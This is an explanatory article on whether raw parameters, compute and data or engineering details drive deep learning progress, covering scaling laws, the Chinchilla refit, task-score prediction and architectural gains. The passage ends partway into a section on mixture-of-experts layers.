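# Whether parameters, compute and data determine deep learning progress, or the engineering details do

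## The claim, its sources and three ways to read it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that engineers write by hand. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and run a procedure that changes those values until the function's outputs fit the examples. Chatbots, image generators and modern speech recognition all work this way. The networks have grown enormously since 2012, as have the text collections and computer clusters that companies use to train them.

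Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from that growth and how much from better engineering. People who hold the commodity assumption treat parameters (the adjustable values), compute (the arithmetic that training takes) and data as bulk inputs. They think the totals largely determine how good the resulting system is, and that an observer can ignore the details. Critics reply that the totals mean little until someone has chosen a suitable network design, text and settings, and that these choices account for much of the progress.

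### What goes into a language model

A small example shows the difference between the totals and the engineering details. Suppose an engineer builds a network to continue English text one character at a time. It has 10 million parameters, which start at random values. The network reads text in units called tokens. Here each token is a single character, though in commercial models a token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. At every position the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the training software compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text.

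The loss measures the network's prediction error. If the network gave the correct token a probability p, the error at that position is log₂(1/p) bits, and the loss is the average over all positions. If the tokens are bytes, a network that gives all 256 possible values equal probability has a loss of 8 bits. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit. After each batch of text, the software calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns those directions into changes to the parameters.

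Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, described the course of such a run in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The network first learns how often letters and spaces occur, which lowers the loss from 8 bits to around 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words lowers it below 3. Near 2, the sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, the output sounds human for a few sentences. People playing the same guessing game reach about 0.7. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements from one experiment. Because loss averages over everything in the text, a mistake that any reader would notice can barely change it. Branwen estimates that always choosing the right pronoun after a woman's name, rather than picking "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

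Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a standard language model it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training the engineer's network on 200 million characters would take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that prompted Branwen's essay, had 175 billion parameters and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which is some 26 million times as many. The three inputs are not independent, since N and D determine the compute.

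These numbers don't determine the network's architecture, which is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. With 10 million parameters, the engineer can build many thin layers or a few wide ones. Almost all current language models use some version of the transformer, whose central operation, self-attention, lets the network combine each token with the ones before it. The engineer also has to pick an optimizer, set its step size, and choose which 200 million characters to use.

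All of this concerns pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then use post-training, which is further training on example answers, people's ratings or tasks with checkable results, to make the model follow instructions rather than merely continue text.

### Where the wording comes from

The word "commodity" comes from an argument in October 2023. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that AI had stopped being a science. Earlier researchers had wanted a theory of cognition, but modern AI engineering, he wrote, was simply a matter of building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, "not about comprehending minds". A commenter called jdp replied that Soares was assuming, without saying so,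 that deep learning systems come from "a few undifferentiated commodity inputs" whose details are unimportant. Or perhaps, jdp added, the details are unimportant only to the people who build the systems.

The phrase is a critic's, and Soares had not put his own view in those terms. Another participant, however, replied that the description seemed mostly true of the most capable systems so far. This person granted that some details mattered but said builders could make progress without a detailed understanding of what they were doing.

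In economics, a good is a commodity when buyers do not care which unit they get. One tonne of copper of a given grade is as good as another. By the same test, an input to deep learning is a commodity if swapping one unit for another of the same size leaves the model unchanged. Arithmetic operations come close to passing. Tokens seem less likely to pass, because a page of a mathematics textbook counts the same as a page of advertising. A parameter has no value apart from its place in a network. But copper also comes in grades, and a moderate version of the assumption that inputs are commodities requires only that units above some quality threshold be interchangeable.

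### Sutton, Branwen and the conditions they set

Much of the view's standing came from *The Bitter Lesson*, published four years before that exchange by one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first but later held progress back, while computation kept getting cheaper.

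Sutton's claim is about the long run and about one kind of detail, the building in of what people know about a subject. He does not say that all learning methods do equally well with the same computation, or imply that two language models with equal budgets would perform equally well. He favours methods that keep improving as computation grows, and names only search and learning as able to do so without limit, but someone still has to find such methods. His own examples contain a good deal of design. The chess program ran on special hardware and software, and the vision networks he praises still use convolution, an operation people devised to apply the same small filter across a whole image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the essay within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019).

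*Nature of progress in Deep Learning* gives a similar account of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom. A specialist from 1989 would have recognized its architecture and training algorithm. Computing infrastructure and software had limited the field in the meantime, and the post credits thousands of engineers with the leap. This supports Sutton on the importance of computation, but it also makes compute look less like a raw material such as copper, since making the operations usable took a great deal of engineering.

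Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* comes closer to the commodity assumption than Sutton's essay does. Its strong version of the idea is that once researchers have a scalable architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The essay attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, where Branwen thought people expected to need large models but also to have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

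GPT-3 was Branwen's main evidence for the strong version. It used an architecture from 2018 and plain next-token prediction, and it was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen even thought that older recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, would probably have worked, and that transformers mostly improved efficiency.

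Even the strong version has conditions. One is that we first find "a scalable architecture". Another is that the training text must be large and varied enough, and a token count does not measure variety. Without enough of both, Branwen argues, the network only memorizes fragments and learns superficial patterns.

His follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), went further. It attributed deep learning's progress "almost entirely" to hardware and its better use, dismissed years of work on automated architecture search as a waste of compute, and suggested that differences between architectures disappear at scale. Branwen has since added notes on how his expectations fared. He had watched for very simple networks without attention to catch up with transformers, but by 2025 he found them still plausible but "distinctly inferior" and absent from practical use. This is informal evidence,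 since he was judging his own forecasts, but the miss concerns architecture, where he had expected differences to disappear at scale.

By 2026 scaling was standard practice in the industry. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models, argues that it is less obvious than it now sounds. The essay lists five things that must all work: the training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimizer with its settings, and the infrastructure. It argues, partly from history, that size alone is not enough. Anyone can make a small network somewhat bigger and see what happens, so if size had been enough, researchers would have discovered scaling much earlier. The author presents the essay as tacit knowledge and admits that much of it is "vibes", so its claims rest on experience rather than measurement.

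The two essays draw opposite conclusions from Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites it as a sign that simple tools suffice for large models. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* says that the field could scale only once it had Adam, because a plainer method fails. Both can be right, since Adam is simple but not interchangeable with every other simple optimizer. The latter essay, from 2026, also grants the other side a good deal, since it describes smooth improvement across orders of magnitude once the five obstacles are out of the way. On this view, engineering details determine whether a model can scale at all, after which progress depends on total parameters, compute and data.

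### Forecasting, replication and understanding

Much of the disagreement comes from running together claims that can be true or false separately. The commodity assumption has at least three readings.

On the forecasting reading, someone who knows the totals can predict the result. How well this holds depends heavily on whether "the result" means loss or abilities. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, clear scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict loss from the inputs) exist only for loss on a fixed distribution of pretraining data, though people talk as if they covered every kind of scaling. In his earlier essay, Branwen extrapolated from GPT-3's loss of about 1.73 to about 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute (these figures are per token and in a different unit from the bits per character above). But he wrote that he did not know what such a model would be able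 to do, and knew of nobody who did. A forecast of loss can therefore succeed while a forecast of abilities fails. Large differences between models with the same totals would count against both kinds of forecast.

The replication reading is that anyone with the same parameters, compute and data gets the same result. This does not follow from the forecasting reading. A laboratory may predict its large runs very well from its small ones because it holds its methods fixed, while a rival with the same inputs but worse methods ends up with a worse model. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that competitors could copy GPT-3 relatively easily, but warns about the "tweaking and special sauce" involved.

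The early record is hard to interpret. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, no other model had come near it in size. Branwen blamed a lack of conviction, which may be right, but if few laboratories tried, their failure to match GPT-3 is weak evidence of how hard that was. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reports that several organizations had built their own versions by May 2022, so the inputs were sufficient for a number of well-staffed groups within two years. The replication reading depends on whether those models were as good as the original for the same compute, which is a separate question.

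On the understanding reading, builders need not know how the parts work. This reading is the closest to what Soares wrote, and to jdp's alternative about the people who build the systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put it optimistically in 2019: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He then compared the work to alchemy. One of Soares's defenders compared it to ancient cooking and medicine, whose practitioners had rules of thumb that worked but no chemistry to explain them. The cooking comparison also shows why this reading does not imply the replication one, because even if a good cook cannot explain a dish, a stranger with the same ingredients may still be unable to make it.

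"How the parts work" can mean two things. Builders may not know what a trained network computes when it answers a question, or they may not know how to train one, including why one run diverges and another does not, or which step size suits which layer. A builder can know a lot about training without knowing what the trained network computes. Soares was worried about the first kind of ignorance when he argued that research on steering AI tends to make it more capable as well. Sutton recommends that researchers stop trying to build in the first kind of knowledge, because he thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He still wants them to build the methods that discover those contents, which takes the second kind of knowledge. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives five conditions that also belong to the second kind, and says that in many cases people understand them at a practitioner's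 level without much theory.

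## How scaling laws turn quantities into predictions

Predicting a model's results from its total parameters, tokens and compute requires a formula, and researchers have published several since 2020. Most are power laws, in which a quantity shrinks by the same proportion each time an input doubles, and the exponent determines that proportion. These formulas provide most of the scientific support for the commodity assumption because they contain only those totals and a few constants. Much of the dispute is about what the constants represent.

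### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They excluded the parameters that encode the vocabulary from the count because the trends were cleaner without them. Loss followed a power law in each input as long as the others did not run short, with an exponent of about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude with no visible bend.

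The regularity is impressive, but loss falls slowly as compute increases. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

The same experiments are the best-known evidence for ignoring architecture. Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count fixed and varied the number of layers, the width of each layer and the number of attention heads. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape OpenAI had used for GPT-2. Across the experiments, the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40, and the loss changed only slightly. The clear exceptions were networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions.

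Shape barely affects the loss, but by the paper's own compute exponent, making up a 3% difference in loss takes 1.03²⁰, or about 1.8, times the compute. A poor choice of shape could therefore nearly double the compute a developer needs to reach a given loss. The experiment also varied only the proportions of transformers, so it shows that a transformer's depth and width are largely interchangeable, but not that all architectures are.

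### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan's power laws head towards a loss of zero as the inputs grow, although the paper acknowledges that the curves must flatten before then. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would make some errors. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this floor into their formula. The group, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results to

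L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss is in nats per token, so the logarithm has base e instead of 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

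The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. The researchers, from the institute Epoch AI, obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two causes for the discrepancy. DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them. There were two signs of a problem in the original results. The reported margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The old constants also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's two other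 methods gave about 20, close to the ratio DeepMind used for the model it trained. The refit also gives about 20.

The correction does not change the form of the formula, which fits the data well apart from a few unusual runs. It also shows that some of the constants remain uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. Their estimates of the exponents are much more precise, with standard errors of about 0.02.

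### Gopher and Chinchilla compared

DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their fits that a much smaller model trained on far more data would do better for the same compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule C = 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal.

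With the original constants, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its predicted loss and its limited data adds 0.25, bringing the loss to 1.99. For Chinchilla, the additions are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is 1.94. Gopher was so large that more parameters could hardly have lowered its loss, but more data could have lowered it substantially. The refit predicts 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which cuts Chinchilla's advantage by about half but keeps it ahead. At the paper's estimate of Gopher's compute, the refit puts the best allocation at about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

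A gap of 0.06 nats is small, roughly the difference between giving the correct token a probability of 13.6% and giving it 14.4%. But on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% and Gopher 37%.

Chinchilla also used a newer version of the optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a slightly different mixture of texts, and it kept a more precise copy of its weights during training. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried the optimizer and precision changes together on a network of 680 million parameters, it clearly did better than with the old set-up. Some of Chinchilla's lead therefore came from engineering details, but they did not measure how much.

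The result rules out the crudest form of the commodity assumption, that compute alone determines the outcome. Someone who knew only how many operations went into training Gopher and Chinchilla could not have predicted which would perform better. The result is compatible with the view that parameters and tokens together determine the outcome, since the formula can rank the two models from those two quantities alone. It also overturned Kaplan's advice to use most new compute for larger networks. The two research groups disagreed partly because they set the learning rate differently.

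### Better coefficients and better exponents

The formula has two inputs, but a developer usually starts from a single compute budget. Once the developer picks N, the budget fixes D at C/(6N). A larger network lowers the parameter penalty and raises the data penalty. The best choice is the point where a small proportional change in N moves the two penalties by equal amounts in opposite directions:

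αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives an N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If the two exponents are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes in its derivation, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget. Putting the two results back into the penalties makes both of them shrink at the same rate, so the loss of a well-planned run depends on compute alone:

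L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

The coefficient K combines the other constants. The original Chinchilla exponents give γ = 0.154, and the refitted ones give 0.178. In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that α and β should both be one third, which makes γ one sixth, or about 0.167. They say the hypothesis needs more testing, but one sixth lies between the two fits and makes the arithmetic easy.

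An engineering improvement can change this curve in two ways. Suppose a new method lowers K by 5% and leaves E and γ unchanged. To reach the same loss, the old method needs m times as much compute, where m^(−1/6) = 0.95, so m = 0.95^(−6), or about 1.36. This number m is called the compute multiplier. It does not depend on the budget C, so it is the same for a student's experiment as for the largest training run in the world.

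Suppose instead that the new method raises γ by 5%, and that the two methods perform equally at some budget. At ten times that budget the multiplier is 10^0.05, or 1.12, and it keeps growing with the budget.

| Compute, relative to the starting budget | Multiplier from a 5% lower coefficient | Multiplier from a 5% higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 10× | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| 100× | 1.36 | 1.26 |
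| 1,000× | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.36 | 2.00 |

At small scale, the better exponent helps less than the better coefficient, and an engineer could easily overlook it. It helps more only after the budget has grown by a factor of about 470.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites the optimizer Muon as an example of a constant gain. With the right settings, Muon is about 40% more compute-efficient than the standard optimizer across scales, which corresponds to a coefficient between 5% and 6% lower. The paper's own method, which adds layers to the network during training, might be an example of a gain that grows with scale. The paper reports a multiplier of 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and projects 2.7 at 10²⁵. That projection is for more than 8,000 times the compute of the largest run,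 and researchers disagree about whether changes of architecture can alter the exponent.

Whether engineering changes the coefficient or the exponent matters a great deal for the commodity assumption. If it changes only the coefficient, a rival can match a laboratory with better methods by buying 1.36 times the compute, and that multiple stays the same at every scale. A moderate version of the assumption is compatible with this. If engineering changes the exponent, the multiple grows with scale until no realistic budget can cover it.

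Constant gains still matter, however, because they multiply. Ten separate 1.36-fold improvements would be worth about 22 times the compute, provided they do not overlap. And because γ is small, it takes a lot of compute to make up differences that look minor on a chart of losses. Liu and Gore revisit the question of shape and find that the ratio of width to number of layers can range from about 20 to 180 while adding less than 5% to the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor. They reasonably call this flat, but with γ at one sixth, making up the difference could still take a third more compute.

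### What the formula holds fixed

The Chinchilla formula has no term for the training objective, the kind of text, the kind of network or the settings. Hoffmann and colleagues kept these constant, or tuned them, in every run. All their models were standard transformers that learned to predict the next token. The main runs drew on one mixture of text, and no run went through the whole collection more than once. They also matched the learning-rate schedule, which gradually reduces the size of the optimizer's steps, to the planned length of each run. In separate tests, a schedule more than 25% too long made the loss noticeably worse, even though N and D were unchanged.

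The constants in the formula therefore still reflect what the researchers held fixed. Kaplan and colleagues similarly note that their own coefficients depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer and so have no fundamental meaning. The constants also change with the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses a fresh fit for C4, a public collection of web pages, with A at about 521, B at about 1,488, the floor at 1.87 and the two exponents set equal, at 0.353. A forecaster who applied the original constants to C4 would get the wrong loss, although DeepMind found that the advice to grow N and D in equal proportion also held for C4 and for computer code.

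The formula can also fail within the model family it describes. The data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered included five runs with very few tokens for their size, fewer than 0.4 per parameter. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The researchers could not explain this and left the five runs out of the main fit.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* says that such failures are normal and that each of the five conditions for scaling becomes harder to meet as models grow.

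The objective must keep rewarding better models of the data and offer no shortcut. Next-token prediction does this unusually well, because the only way to lower the loss is to predict the text. The data must contain patterns of almost unlimited complexity that a network can learn. Extra size is wasted if the patterns are simple enough for a modest network to master, or if the text is mostly noise. The architecture must be able to represent those patterns and keep the numbers passing through it from exploding or vanishing as engineers add layers and width. The optimizer and its settings must keep lowering the loss without becoming unstable. The software and hardware must also work at full scale. The essay gives the example of a bug that leaks a trace of the token a network is supposed to predict. A small network cannot exploit the leak, so the bug does no visible harm, but a large one learns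 to rely on it and the run collapses.

If this account is right, the smoothness of the published curves is real, but it describes competent training rather than training in general. Researchers fit scaling laws to runs that worked, and those runs worked because somebody had already met the five conditions. The conditions are better at explaining why a scaling attempt fails completely than why one successful model beats another. The essay also makes the stronger claim that laboratories have stopped training Chinchilla-style models on general web text, and that this sort of scaling accounts for only a small part of AI's recent progress.

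Even for runs that satisfy every condition, extrapolation has limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirms that the Chinchilla formula fits DeepMind's data well when fitted to all of it. Developers most need the formula to predict high-compute runs from low-compute ones, but when it was fitted only to the low-compute runs, its errors on the high-compute runs grew as the gap in compute widened.

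### From loss to performance on tasks

The predictions so far concern loss, but most people want to know whether a model can solve an equation or repair a program. Loss is averaged over web text, most of which has little to do with either skill. The essay on the five conditions argues that as models improve, further reductions in loss do less to improve these skills. Early on, a model that gets better at predicting web pages also gets better at arithmetic and code, since web pages contain some of both. Later, the remaining gains come from things like forum slang and celebrity news, and progress on hard mathematics becomes very slow.

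Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a model's loss can be used to predict its score on a task. When the score is a linear function of loss after a simple transformation, a few small models are enough to predict the score of a large one. The researchers found this pattern in 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier scaling study. On the other 28, larger models sometimes did worse, or scores rose and then fell, varied erratically, or showed no trend. On some tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply, so a forecaster could not have predicted the rise from small models alone.

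They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training collection looked better than another when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code. On another test, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, even though both groups had trained on C4. The two groups' test setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

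The 39% figure describes one set of models and tasks, not a general rate. Some of the disorder probably comes from the measurements. In one study, a reading test called BoolQ seemed to have no trend because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was easier to see in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

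The data may be part of the explanation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even when developers change the size, settings, architecture or tokenizer. This supports part of the commodity assumption, because it suggests that a better optimizer or network design improves task performance largely by lowering the loss, so the loss can summarize the effects of many details. The correspondence fails when the data change, and the choice of data is one of a developer's main decisions.

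Other researchers have tried to predict scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) directly from compute, without predicting loss first. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. On 12 popular benchmarks, accuracy Q followed the rule −log Q = A/C^α, where C is training compute and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the rule to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and then predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

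This is a success for forecasting, but it contradicts Lourie and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so their rule applies only once a model has begun to succeed at a task and would not cover a sudden jump from zero. The extrapolation is also short compared with the factor of a thousand between a small experiment and a frontier model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does not look for a single formula, on the grounds that some tasks improve with scale while others level off or get worse. It instead trains a neural network to predict the scores, and over 66 tasks the network's average error was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a conventional curve. Prediction thus seems possible for many tasks, but it requires a record of how accuracy on each task has developed so far, which the totals alone do not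 supply.

Performance is hardest to predict on tasks where all the small models score close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make such tasks easier in small steps, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even a small model gets some answers right, and accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases. The researchers fit a single S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both compute and help, then read off the accuracy at zero help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the true figure, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the typical error from 21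 points to 4.3.

A thousandfold extrapolation of a task score is much larger than what Lourie and colleagues had found reliable a year earlier, and it weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable in principle. But the main result covers one large model on one benchmark, and the method needs either worked solutions or a stronger model to give the hints. The method also works within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way, changing only the scale. The result therefore supports the forecasting reading of the commodity assumption, but not the replication reading.

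## Architecture: a constant gain or one that grows with scale

On a log-log plot, the reducible loss of well-planned runs falls along a straight line as compute grows. The commodity assumption can still hold if a new architecture only shifts this line by changing the coefficient, but it is harder to defend if the architecture changes the exponent, which is the line's slope, because the gain then varies with scale.

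### The case for a fixed slope

The idea that architecture does not change the slope predates the scaling laws for transformers. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) measured how error falls with more training data in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They found power laws in all four fields, with exponents that theory could not yet explain. Better network designs shifted the curves but hardly changed their slope. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, also found that the exponent for training data in machine translation stayed stable under several changes to the set-up. Chen and colleagues cite both papers as sources of the conventional wisdom that architecture affects only the constants in front of the power law, a general claim they dispute.

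*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), from Google and DeepMind, compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale. The ten included the standard transformer, a version that applies the same layers repeatedly, networks built on convolution, and MLP-Mixers, which have no attention.

If two designs have the same exponent and the same floor, the ratio of their reducible losses is constant, so their ranking is the same at every budget. A reversal therefore means that the exponents or the floors differ, that at least one curve is not a power law over the range in question, or that the training settings suited one design better at some sizes than at others. In any of these cases, a developer who picks an architecture from small experiments could pick the wrong one for a larger model.

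Both sets of findings can be right. Bansal and colleagues' result concerns the exponent for data. A design could change the exponent for parameters without changing the one for data, and the compute exponent depends on both.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress from small experiments

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the most detailed test so far, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

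The group, based mainly at MIT, started with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see what it contributes. They swapped one modern component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters for an alternative, usually an older one. They then measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

| Modern component | Alternative | Compute multiplier |
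|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm rescaling | Standard layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

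None of these changes doubles efficiency by itself, and their combined gain is smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the components in their older form. Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted efficiency for the modern network of 3.55 times that of the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. When they included the step from pre-transformer networks, the predicted figure was 21.7 and the measured figure was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

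The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives a smaller discrepancy, with figures of 2.7 and 5.9. Either way, the improvements overlap, so a list of published gains overstates what a developer would get from adopting all of them.

The next experiment compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard language architecture before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes tokens in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly. The group trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, all on C4 web text. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they obtained compute exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

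The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its exponent is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. This multiplier grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C makes the multiplier about 2.4 times larger. In 2022, Branwen had suggested that differences between architectures would instead disappear at scale.

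Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer contributes a factor of 352, and changing from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens contributes 3.7. Everything else contributes 2.6, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and by that measure the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Their LSTMs already had a good balance of parameters and tokens, so if the transformer has one too, the change of architecture alone is equivalent to using about 1,300 times the compute.

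The reconstruction still falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers or many small inventions might explain the difference, as might errors in the extrapolation. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations by the rule C = 6ND, so the lines extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured progress in these scenarios, so the ranking of causes is more certain than the total.

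The networks were also very small. The largest LSTM had a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about 19 million of its 20.5 million parameters were in the vocabulary table and little more than a million were in the LSTM layer itself. The transformers gained layers as they grew, while the LSTMs had a single layer at every size because a second layer made them worse. But few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The researchers point out that people thought for years that plain gradient descent was unsuitable for transformers, until someone found settings with which it nearly matched Adam. However, the experiments may also understate the transformer's advantage, because the training sequences were only 128 tokens long and Kaplan and colleagues had linked that advantage to the transformer's use of long contexts.

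Any such total also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A large figure for algorithmic progress can therefore reflect how badly an abandoned design would have scaled, rather than improvement in current designs.

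The results only partly support the commodity assumption. Most of the changes that researchers made to the transformer between 2017 and 2023 look like small constant gains, which a rival could offset with a modest amount of extra compute. But on these estimates, a laboratory that had kept scaling LSTMs instead of switching to the transformer could not have caught up by adding compute.

### When parameters and compute come apart

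Mixture-of-experts layers cause a different problem by making it unclear what a parameter count measures. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

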